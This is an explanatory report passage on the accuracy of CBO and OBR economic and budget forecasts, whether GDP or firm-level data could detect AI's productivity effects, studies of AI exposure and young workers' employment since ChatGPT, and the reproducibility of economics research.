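Forecasters define an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error in a growth forecast means the forecast was too optimistic. Suppose someone forecasts growth of 2% in each of four years. The economy grows by 1%, 2.5% and 2.5%, then shrinks by 1% in a recession. The errors are +1, −0.5, −0.5 and +3 percentage points. There are three usual ways to summarise them.

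| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (bias) | (1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 3) ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| Mean absolute error | (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 3) ÷ 4 | 1.25 |
| Root mean square error | √((1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 9) ÷ 4) | 1.62 |

Overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the mean error, so a forecaster who is badly wrong in both directions can still have a mean error of zero. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, regardless of direction. The root mean square error gives large misses extra weight, and here the recession year accounts for most of that error.

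The square of the root mean square error equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. In the example, 2.62 = 0.56 + 2.06, so bias accounts for about a fifth of the total. A forecaster who notices a bias can correct it, but doing so doesn't reduce the variance.

In its *Economic Forecasting Record*, CBO (2023) compares forecast and actual growth averaged over two or five years. In January 2017, for example, it forecast average growth of 2.2% for 2017 and 2018. Growth averaged 2.6%, an error of −0.4 percentage points. Because these are errors in an annual rate, they add up over time. If growth is one percentage point a year lower than forecast for five years, GDP ends up about 5% below the forecast.

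### CBO, the White House and private forecasters

The 2023 edition compares CBO's forecasts with those of the Administration (the White House's forecasters) and the Blue Chip consensus, an average of about 50 private forecasts. The table shows their errors for real GDP growth, in percentage points a year, for two-year forecasts from 1980 to 2021 and five-year forecasts from 1979 to 2018.

| Measure | CBO | Administration | Blue Chip |
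|---|---|---|---|
| Two years: mean error | about 0 | 0.3 | about 0 |
| Two years: mean absolute error | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Two years: root mean square error | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Five years: mean error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Five years: mean absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Five years: root mean square error | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

CBO's forecasts have been about as accurate as the private consensus and slightly more accurate than the Administration's. CBO was more accurate than the Administration by a statistically significant margin in four of 20 combinations of variable and forecast horizon, and less accurate by such a margin in none. CBO's five-year growth forecasts are no less accurate than its two-year ones, because a recession and the recovery partly offset each other over a longer period.

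All three tend to miss in the same direction at the same time, so their agreement is weak evidence that a forecast is right. The comparison doesn't test whether any of them beats a naive benchmark. The CBO (2025) update adds another group of private forecasters, the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

Some of the Administration's optimism may come from assuming that Congress will enact the president's proposals, whereas CBO has to assume that current law continues. In its latest budget, the White House (2026) expects annual growth about 1.1 percentage points above the Blue Chip forecast, more than twice its average five-year overestimate. It estimates that growth one point lower throughout 2026–2036, with no change in unemployment, would add $4.3 trillion to deficits. If the usual half-point overestimate lasted for all eleven years, deficits would be about $2.2 trillion larger than projected.

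### Why the forecasts missed

Recessions cause the largest forecast errors. Forecasters rarely predict them, often don't recognise them until well after they have begun, and since the early 1990s have overestimated how fast the economy recovers. CBO also attributes errors to oil prices, falling interest rates, data revisions and the pandemic. Two other causes matter more for forecasting AI's effects.

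The first is a change in the trend of labour productivity, or output per hour. CBO identifies three:

- In 1974, growth fell from an average of 2.8% a year to about 1.5%. Most forecasters expected the old trend to return, and their growth forecasts for the late 1970s were too high.
- In 1997, growth rose to more than 3% a year for nearly a decade, partly because of information technology. Forecasters underestimated it for several years.
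- In 2006, growth slowed to 1.4% a year, for reasons that economists still don't fully understand.

The 1997 shift is the closest precedent for an AI boom. Firms were investing heavily in a new technology, but forecasters took years to recognise the faster trend. CBO notes that such shifts are easy to identify only several years later. If AI raised productivity sharply in 2027, official forecasts would probably be too low for a while, even though forecasters already expect some gain.

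The other cause is a fall in labour's share of income, which dropped in the early 2000s as pay failed to keep up with GDP and has since partly recovered. CBO's five-year forecasts overestimated growth in wages and salaries by an average of 0.9 percentage points a year. But they also overestimated growth in GDP before adjusting for inflation, by 0.7 points, so the falling labour share explains only a small part of the error in the pay forecasts. AI could make this part much larger. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share falls by 15 percentage points by 2030.

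### Revenue is harder to forecast than spending

CBO evaluates its budget projections separately. Its main test covers the "budget year", which begins a few months after it publishes its spring projections. It first adjusts the old projections for laws that Congress passed later, so that the errors it measures don't include the effects of new legislation.

On that basis, CBO (2026) reports average absolute errors of 6% for revenue, 3% for spending, and 1.1% of GDP for the deficit. For fiscal year 2025, the June 2024 projections were too low by $334 billion (6%) for revenue and $121 billion (2%) for spending, so the deficit was $214 billion smaller than projected.

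More than a third of the error in projected revenue came from tariffs, which the Administration raised after CBO made its projections. Without customs duties, the error in the projected deficit falls to $95 billion, or 0.3% of GDP. CBO still counts the tariff increases as errors because it is often hard to separate the effects of administrative policy changes from other factors. A fair test of an AI budget model would face the same difficulty in separating policy changes from other sources of error.

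CBO's average error in forecasting revenue is 3% for payroll taxes, 8% for individual income taxes and 18% for corporate income taxes. If AI moves income from wages to profits, more of the government's revenue will come from the taxes that are hardest to forecast. Share prices add to the uncertainty. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the companies in the S&P 500 index were worth 30% more than when CBO prepared its forecast, and CBO thinks this probably increased income tax receipts from capital gains and retirement accounts.

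The average revenue error is also larger than most projected gains from AI. A 6% error on 2025 revenue of $5.2 trillion is about $310 billion, while Iselin and Nunn's rapid-growth scenario adds as much as $216 billion in 2030. Revenue that year could exceed CBO's projection by $216 billion with no contribution from AI.

### The OBR's optimism about productivity

The OBR has overestimated growth more consistently than CBO. The OBR's 2025 evaluation found that its five-year-ahead forecasts had overestimated growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year, mostly because it expected a recovery in productivity that didn't happen. The OBR began forecasting in 2010, so its whole record falls in a period of weak productivity. CBO's record covers periods of both strong and weak growth, and many of its errors cancel out.

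In March 2025 the OBR acknowledged that its successive forecasts of trend productivity growth had been too optimistic (OBR, 2025). Over ten years it had cut its assumption from about 2.2% a year to 1.25%. *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025), a paper from the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, dates the largest cut to November 2017, when the OBR lowered its forecast by 0.6 percentage points. The 1.25% assumption was roughly halfway between average growth in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis (2.2%) and in the decade after it (0.5%). Since the pandemic, productivity had grown by about 0.1% a year. In November 2025 the OBR cut the assumption again, to 1%.

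These revisions suggest that forecasters are slow to abandon an old trend. That is reasonable when a single year's data are unreliable, but it means the errors of successive forecasts aren't independent, so ten forecasts of the same recovery provide little more evidence than one.

### How well did the OBR's scenarios work?

The OBR also publishes scenarios, and its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares those for the pandemic and the 2022 energy shock with what happened. This comparison is the nearest thing to a test of the scenarios that economists now publish for AI.

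In July 2020 the OBR described three scenarios, in which GDP recovered to its earlier peak by early 2021, by the end of 2022, or only in late 2024. Actual GDP stayed between the first two paths. But the OBR used the same inflation path in all three scenarios, and consumer prices rose by 23.8% in the five years to 2024–25, compared with 7.7% in the scenarios.

The projection of government borrowing looks much more accurate than it was if only the deficit is checked. The central scenario had borrowing at around 5% of GDP in the later years, and actual borrowing was 5.2% in 2024–25. But spending that year was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, mainly because of inflation and later policy decisions.

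The OBR evaluates this scenario instead of its official March 2020 forecast, which it prepared before the scale of the pandemic was clear. It discloses this and publishes results for both, but the choice makes its five-year record for 2024–25 look better than using the official forecast would.

The OBR takes its energy price assumptions from financial markets, and gas prices in 2022–23 were five times higher than markets had expected in March 2021. By March 2023 it was publishing scenarios with higher and lower prices, and the outcome for 2023–24 was much closer to the lower-price scenario than to the central forecast.

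Varying the price didn't correct an error in the model itself, which would have made the inflation forecast too low even with the right energy price. The OBR had assumed that knock-on effects, such as workers winning higher pay, would add 25% to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation. It later put the figure nearer 50%. If energy directly added 4 points to inflation, the model would have given a total of 5 points when the true total was nearer 6.

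Most AI scenarios vary the speed of adoption, much as other scenarios vary the energy price, but keep fixed the assumptions that turn adoption into job losses or tax revenue. The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues all leave out recessions, just as the OBR's three pandemic scenarios all used the same inflation path.

Outside forecasters did no better than the OBR overall. The economy grew 1.1% in 2024. Two years ahead, the OBR had forecast 1.8% and the typical outside forecast was 1.0%. One year ahead, the OBR was closer, forecasting 0.8% when the typical outside forecast was 0.3%. Both the OBR and outside forecasters underestimated borrowing at every horizon.

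### Could GDP show whether the AI boost was right?

CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The typical error in its five-year growth forecasts is 1.1 points, eleven times as large. The table makes the same comparison for other estimates. The comparison for Korinek and colleagues is based on the assumption that the GDP gains they project for 2030 build up evenly over five years.

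| Estimate | Added growth (points a year) | Share of CBO's typical five-year error |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | under 0.07 | 6% |
| CBO | 0.1 | 9% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | 0.3 | 29% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 62% |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | 1.6 | 146% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 5.7 | 520% |

GDP data could therefore confirm or rule out the extreme scenario within a few years, but they can't distinguish Acemoglu's estimate from CBO's, or either from zero. To detect an effect of 0.1 percentage points, an analyst would want the uncertainty in the average error to be no more than about 0.05 points. With a typical error of 1.1 points and independent errors, that would take (1.1 ÷ 0.05)² = 484 five-year periods, or more than 2,400 years of data.

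Short-term growth forecasts are too uncertain to help detect the AI boost. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range 34 times as wide as the 0.1-point AI boost. Measurements of what actually happened can be uncertain too. Official data showed British output per hour falling by 0.5% in the year to mid-2025, but when Thwaites and Christensen replaced the flawed survey of hours worked with estimates that draw on tax records, they found a rise of 1.6%.

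A growth assumption can affect a budget even when it is too small to test. Thwaites and Christensen estimated that cutting British productivity growth by 0.2 points a year would cost the government £14 billion in the fourth year, so 0.1 points is worth about £7 billion. If the White House's rule scales down evenly, 0.1 points of growth is worth about $430 billion over eleven years. Legislators could spend that money long before anyone could tell from GDP whether AI had produced the extra growth.

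### What finer data could show

Comparing industries or firms that use AI with non-users removes much of the effect of recessions and interest rates, which affect both groups.

If all of CBO's 0.1 points came from industries that produce a fifth of GDP, productivity growth in those industries would have to rise by 0.5 points a year. Suppose an analyst compares 30 of these industries with 30 others, and each industry's growth over five years varies by about 1.5 points for unrelated reasons. The uncertainty in the difference would be 1.5 × √(2 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.39 points, so a gap of 0.5 points would be suggestive at best. With 1,000 firms in each group and variation of 5 points between firms, the uncertainty would fall to 5 × √(2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.22 points, and the same gap would probably be detectable.

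Analysts would need records of which firms adopted AI, when, and for how much of their work, linked to each firm's output and hours before and after adoption. Simply comparing adopters with other firms could still mislead them, because well-run firms may adopt AI first and would have grown faster anyway. Adopters may also take customers from rivals, which widens the gap between the two groups without raising national output as much. Following the same firms over time helps with the first problem, and industry-wide data help with the second.

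An analyst could then multiply the measured gain by the share of the economy that has adopted AI and compare the result with CBO's 0.1 points. This would test the two assumptions behind CBO's figure without waiting for GDP data. Tax data could provide a similar check on budget forecasts. CBO expects the reasons for its 2025 revenue errors to become clearer over the next two years, as more detailed returns arrive. Separating tax on wages from tax on profits and capital gains would show whether income is moving from workers to owners, though not whether AI is the cause.

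## Do exposure-based predictions match employment since 2022?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many economists treat that date as the start of a natural experiment. They group occupations by exposure score and test whether employment in the more exposed groups has fallen behind. This comparison can detect effects far too small to see in GDP.

### How the comparison works

Suppose employment in the most exposed occupations falls by 4% between late 2022 and 2026, while employment in the least exposed grows by 6%. Attributing this gap of 10 percentage points to AI requires three assumptions. First, both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, which economists call parallel trends. Second, the exposure score identifies the exposed occupations correctly, though many scores come from AI models that often give conflicting results. Third, AI has not affected employment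 in the least exposed group, because that group is used to estimate what would have happened without AI.

Researchers can partly check the first assumption by testing whether the groups moved together before November 2022. This is hard because the pandemic moved office work into people's homes, technology companies hired heavily and then stopped, and US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

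### Young workers in payroll records

The most widely discussed result, on workers aged 22 to 25, comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from ADP, a US payroll company. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups using the GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.

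Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The researchers also found no widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

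The shortfall has grown from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. Comparing the 19% with the 13% that made headlines in 2025 would overstate the change, because the 13% came from a model that adjusts for shocks to each firm. Estimates from such models still point towards a decline for young workers, but their precision varies between samples, and they changed more than the simple comparison did when the team improved its data processing.

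Employment changes also differed by type of AI use. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, young workers' employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation of extra automated use. Use that helps a person do the task had no significant relationship with young workers' employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. These results support exposure scores that separate the two kinds of use.

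Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds a similar pattern in government records that match employers to their employees. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from reduced hiring.

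Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after the release, which is puzzling because even in early 2024 only about 5% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. Employers may have hired less in anticipation of AI, or staff may have used chatbots without their employers knowing. Otherwise, something else that happened in late 2022 must explain part of the drop.

### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

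*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues that exposed jobs began to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release. It uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk is usually 20 to 80% lower in exposed occupations, but this gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters of 2023 and 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the risk in the most exposed occupations levelled off instead of rising faster.

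Frank and his co-authors also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already taking a smaller share of exposed jobs than earlier graduates had, months before ChatGPT's release. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Harvard economist David Deming also dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT and suspects remote work is the cause.

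Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the two groups diverged before ChatGPT, but argue that the earlier divergence can't explain the whole gap. By their figures, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed during the pandemic, peaking in mid-2020. They had lost that gain by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points further. A correction of pandemic over-hiring should have stopped once the two groups returned to their earlier balance, but the decline continued for more than three years.

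The argument works well against temporary causes but is weaker against lasting ones. The researchers name remote work and the pandemic's damage to education as other possible causes. Their position has also changed between versions. Equitable Growth reports that in February 2026 they acknowledged that declines before 2024 were probably linked to macroeconomic factors.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

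To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that differ in AI exposure but are similar in some other respect. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25. A standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. If a gap is less than about twice its standard error, the true gap could easily be zero.

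| Controls | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done remotely | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote job adverts | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected technology companies, although the gap remains when those companies are excluded. Using a different method, Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025,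 but not the sudden fall in hiring.

Researchers still disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. A 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, found that the link is much weaker after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found that exposure predicts fewer young hires. They attribute the disagreement to differences in the data, and possibly in how each team defines a junior worker. A New York Fed analysis reported by OPB supports the remote work explanation and found that AI did not explain rising unemployment among young graduates.

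Of the three controls, education changes the estimate most. Controlling for it halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, and adding the other two leaves an estimate that could be zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two possible explanations. If generative AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for degrees removes part of AI's real effect, and the 18-point estimate is better. The 9-point estimate is better if something else has harmed graduates since the pandemic. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

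### Can a hiring slowdown produce the same pattern?

Comparing young and experienced workers in the same occupations is a limited check on whether a slump in office work explains lower employment among the young. A slump should reduce employment in both groups, but employers can cut staff by hiring less instead of dismissing anyone, and then the young bear nearly all of the cuts.

Suppose a company employs 400 people aged 22 to 25, with 100 of each age. Every year 100 of them turn 26, and the company hires 100 new 22-year-olds. If it cuts that hiring by a fifth, it will employ 320 people in the age group after four years. That is a 20% fall, close to the shortfall in the ADP data, even though nobody has lost a job. The number of employees in their forties would hardly change, because few of them are new hires.

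Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo makes a similar argument, blaming the weak entry-level market on an economy in which employers neither hire nor fire much (reported in Fortune, 2026). The ADP records also indicate that slower hiring is the cause, since separations (people leaving their jobs for any reason) fell at least as much for young workers in exposed occupations as for those in less exposed ones.

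Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears among 18–21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, exposed and less exposed occupations rely on new entrants to a similar extent, so a general slowdown should have affected both alike. This is a good answer to the claim that the gap is a by-product of who is entering work, but it doesn't explain why employers cut hiring more in exposed occupations. The cause could be AI or something else about office jobs.

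### Why household surveys find less

The payroll results look larger than those from household surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. From 2022 to 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data and 2.2 points in the survey. The confidence interval for the survey estimate includes zero.

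The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where young workers in exposed jobs lost ground in the ADP data but gained a lot in the survey. Part of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates migration, which altered the survey's weights. Without the weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points. The ADP sample also has few small firms, so young people who found work at start-ups would count as missing. The researchers warn against applying their figures to the whole economy.

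Survey data on unemployment show an even smaller effect. Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% who have none. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has barely changed since ChatGPT's release.

Their test could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore pick up a rise in unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, a doubling like that of the national rate in the 2007–09 recession, but it might miss an employment shortfall confined to the young. If 22–25-year-olds make up 8% of exposed workers, a 19% shortfall among them equals about 1.5% of all exposed workers. If half of those people found other work or went back to college, unemployment would rise by less than one point. Many of the rest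 would not be counted, because the survey lists no occupation for people who have never had a job.

Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured how often young people start new jobs. Each month about 2% of 22–25-year-olds start a job in an occupation with no exposure, and that rate has been stable. The rate for highly exposed occupations has averaged 14% lower since ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though the drop is barely statistically significant. Workers over 25 show no such drop. These findings match the ADP results in direction, but the young people who were not hired may have stayed in jobs they already had.

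### The same survey, opposite conclusions

Eckhardt and Goldschlag's *AI and Jobs*, an August 2025 study from the Economic Innovation Group, also used the Current Population Survey and ranked occupations by the AIOE, the index built from human abilities. Between 2022 and early 2025, the unemployment rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 among the least exposed fifth. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force or to switch to less exposed occupations.

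Exposed workers did better by 0.64 points, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag don't attribute the gap to AI, because these workers also have more education and higher pay, either of which could have protected them. The same caution applies when exposed workers do worse.

They then repeated the analysis with four other exposure measures. The results were broadly similar, but unemployment rose slightly more for exposed workers under two of the five measures, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Both use a language model's ratings of tasks, so the choice of score mattered here too.

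Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found much larger effects in the same survey. To let exposure scores change as AI improves, they asked language models what share of each task AI could do at five stages, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to agents that complete whole jobs with little supervision. A customer service representative's exposure rises from about 50% at the second stage to more than 80% at the fourth. They then compared changes in exposure with changes in employment between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25.

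According to Lund and colleagues, a 10-point rise in exposure was associated with employment 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points lower. If that held for customer service, a 30-point rise would mean employment 17 to 26 points lower across workers of all ages. That is hard to reconcile with the ADP data, in which total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew. Dominski and Lee acknowledge that the survey isn't designed to represent single occupations, and they excluded those with too few respondents. They also found the largest effects among workers under 30 and over 50, but employment in the older group did not decline in the ADP data.

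### Evidence from Europe

Another approach is to survey workers about their AI use instead of relying on exposure scores. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly government records of pay and hours through December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had encouraged or introduced chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. Yet the researchers found no change in earnings or hours, and they ruled out effects larger than 2% for individual workers or workplaces two years after ChatGPT's release.

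This is strong evidence about people who already had jobs, and the records measure pay more reliably than survey answers do. But a survey of workers can't include graduates whom nobody hired, although a large drop in hiring should have shown up in workplaces' total hours. The data also end 18 months before the latest ADP records, and the ADP gap kept growing during those months. Danish employers may also respond differently from American ones.

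*Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, February 2026) uses online résumés collected by the data company Revelio Labs to track employment from January 2021 to October 2025 at 3,907 large firms in the United States and 2,150 in the EU. The same model, applied to both regions, compares groups of occupations within the same firm and month, so a company-wide hiring freeze doesn't affect the result. Among junior workers, one step above entry level, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed by 5.3% in the United States and 4.0% in the EU. Among entry-level workers, the relative fall was about 3% in both.

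These effects are much smaller than the ADP shortfall, partly because the model removes anything that happened to the whole firm, which would include using AI to hold down hiring throughout the firm. The data also classify people by the seniority of their job title and leave out small firms.

The researchers' choice of exposure score is a more serious problem. They built the score from the tone of news coverage about tasks and jobs. In a trial on 30 large companies, they compared it with versions of the Eloundou ratings and chose it because it matched employment declines most closely. With the original ratings, junior employment fell by 5.4% in the least exposed fifth and 9.2% in the most exposed. With the news-based score, it fell by 1.9% and 12.4%. Choosing a score because it fits the outcome makes the later test easier to pass. News coverage may also reflect job cuts that have already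 happened.

### Results from autumn 2026

The newest studies still disagree. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates is always nearly two points higher in summer, so they compared these months with the same months of the previous four years. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one raised the rate by almost two points without changing that conclusion.

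Three of the four comparison summers came after ChatGPT's release. If AI has been gradually reducing graduate hiring since 2023, part of the effect is already in the baseline. Fairlie and Wu chose this design because they think 2026 may be the first year when enough workplaces use AI for its effects to be visible. They did find some evidence of higher graduate unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

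*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (8 October 2026), reports that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. It also reports that fewer contracts have ended and that firms using AI intensively employ about as many people in total as other firms. Swedish research described in Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) also found fewer young people entering exposed jobs, while older workers' employment rose. It linked the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weaker economy.

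Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, looked at industries instead of occupations. Using US records of jobs gained and lost at workplaces through the first quarter of 2026, they found no relationship between exposure to language models and either the jobs that existing businesses cut or those that new businesses created. In their model, paid hours would have fallen by 4.6% if AI's full efficiency gain had arrived at once. Spread over seven years, the same gain lowers hours by only about 0.25% before they recover. That drop is too small to distinguish from no effect, so their finding does little to rule out a gradual effect of AI.

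Esposito and Zhang also explain why early data may exaggerate losses. Payroll statistics record cuts at existing firms promptly, but new firms take years to grow. During the computer era, older firms lost 5.7 million jobs between 1978 and 1998, while total employment grew by 37 million. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 held 42% of US payroll jobs.

### From a gap to a number of jobs

The tests support using exposure scores to rank occupations, within limits. In the United States, and probably in France and Sweden, hiring of young people has weakened more in occupations that rank high. For workers over 35, the scores are almost unrelated to who has gained or lost employment since 2022. Part of the match for young workers may reflect trends in office work in general rather than exposure to AI.

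A gap can't be converted into a number of jobs lost. The table uses an example economy with 1,000 workers in exposed occupations and 1,000 in others. The gap is 10 percentage points in every row.

| Exposed workers | Other workers | Total | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 → 950 | 1,000 → 1,050 | 2,000 | none |
| 1,000 → 1,000 | 1,000 → 1,100 | 2,100 | +5% |
| 1,000 → 850 | 1,000 → 950 | 1,800 | −10% |

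In the first row, 50 people who would have worked in exposed occupations took other jobs instead. Each of them counts twice in the gap, once as a loss in the exposed group and once as a gain in the comparison group. Nobody is out of work, although some may earn less.

AI can also reduce employment among people whose own work it doesn't touch. Eckhardt and Goldschlag give the example of a firm with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI takes over a third of the skilled worker's tasks, the skilled worker uses the spare time to do the work of one of the others, and the firm lays that person off. The job loss falls on the unexposed group, so the test would make AI appear to help exposed workers.

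Similar unemployment trends among young people with and without degrees don't rule out an effect from AI. Graduates who can't find office work may compete for jobs in shops and restaurants, which would raise unemployment for both groups. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, notes that unemployment has risen for both groups over the past three years and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. A weak economy is the simpler explanation, and Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a parallel rise to AI.

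The gap between occupations in the ADP figures is consistent with either a large loss of jobs to AI or no net loss. In November 2022, the two most exposed groups of occupations held about 57% of jobs for 22–25-year-olds. Employment then fell 11% in those occupations and rose 10% in the others, leaving total employment for the age group about 2% lower. If the less exposed occupations show what would have happened without AI, AI reduced employment in the exposed ones by 21% of its November 2022 level, or 12% of all jobs in the age group. If instead employment in both would have fallen by 2% without AI, and young people moved from the exposed occupations to the others, AI eliminated no jobs on balance and about 5% of the age group ended up in a different kind of work.

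These workers make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even the 12% would amount to less than 1.2% of all jobs in it. That is far below the 9% Goldman Sachs expects over ten years, but it covers less than four years and only one age group. Chopard, Cotet and colleagues conclude in the French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* that studies so far can't determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and few firms use AI extensively.

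## Can outsiders reproduce the estimates?

Outsiders can test a published result in three ways, which Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, distinguish as follows:

- Reproducible: someone else gets the same result from the same data and methods.
- Robust: the result survives reasonable changes to the analysis of the same data.
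- Replicable: the result also appears in new data.

To reproduce the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an outsider would run the team's code on the same ADP records and look for the same 19% shortfall in young workers' employment. A robustness check would make a different reasonable choice, such as adding a control for education. A replication would use another data source, such as the Census Bureau's survey.

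An estimate that outsiders can reproduce may still be wrong, because a spreadsheet with a wrong formula gives the same wrong answer every time. But outsiders have to be able to rebuild an estimate to find such a mistake.

### What large checks of published economics found

In *Is Economics Research Replicable?* (2015), the economists Andrew Chang and Phillip Li tried to reproduce 67 papers from 13 economics journals. They reproduced the main qualitative result of 22 papers (33%) without contacting the authors. With the authors' help, and leaving out eight papers that needed confidential data or software they didn't have, they succeeded with 29 of 59 (49%). Authors supplied data and code files for 29 of the 35 papers in journals that required them, and for 11 of the 26 in journals that didn't.

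Results have improved since, at least in journals with strict rules. Brodeur and colleagues, working through the Institute for Replication, a research network, examined 110 papers published in 2022 and 2023 by 12 economics and political science journals, and reproduced 85% of the results. In *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, Saunders gives 53.6% on the equivalent measure for a separate project covering papers from 2009 to 2018. In the 12 journals, the share of papers with replication files rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–23. At journals that appointed a data editor to check authors' files before publication, much of the improvement came within a year.

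Robustness was lower. When the teams changed the analysis but kept the data, 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The rate depended on what they changed.

| What the teams changed | Estimates that stayed significant in the same direction |
|---|---|
| How they measured the explanatory variable | 78% |
| Control variables | 78% |
| Which observations they included | 64% |
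| How they measured the outcome | 45% |
| The data (new data added) | 87% |

The 78% is only partly reassuring for studies of AI and jobs, where the exposure score is the explanatory variable, because it covers mild changes such as taking logarithms. Replacing one AI model's ratings with another's, as Yin and her co-authors did, is a bigger change. Researchers on AI also use different outcomes, including employment, unemployment and new hires, and their conclusions often depend on which outcome they use. The 45% for changes of outcome comes from only 96 estimates.

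The 87% for new data is probably too high to use as a general guide, because the new data could be just a later wave of the same survey. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers a wider range of fields and measures success in 13 ways, with rates from 28.6% to 74.8% and a median of 49.3%. That project repeated only studies with positive results, so some decline was to be expected.

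Brodeur and colleagues warn that their sample may give an upper bound on reproducibility, since it comes from leading journals that enforce data sharing and includes many studies using public data. More experienced teams also found fewer robust results. AI projections often first appear as bank research, working papers or staff reports, which no data editor has checked.

### Which rules apply to whom

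The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, covers the association's journals. Before a journal accepts a paper, the authors must supply enough data and code for others to replicate it, and the data editor checks both. If the data are private, the authors must still publish the code, explain how an outsider could get access and what it would cost, and keep the files for at least five years. Offering data "upon request" is generally not acceptable if the authors decide who gets them. The Journal of Political Economy (JPE) also publishes a paper only if its results pass a reproducibility check.

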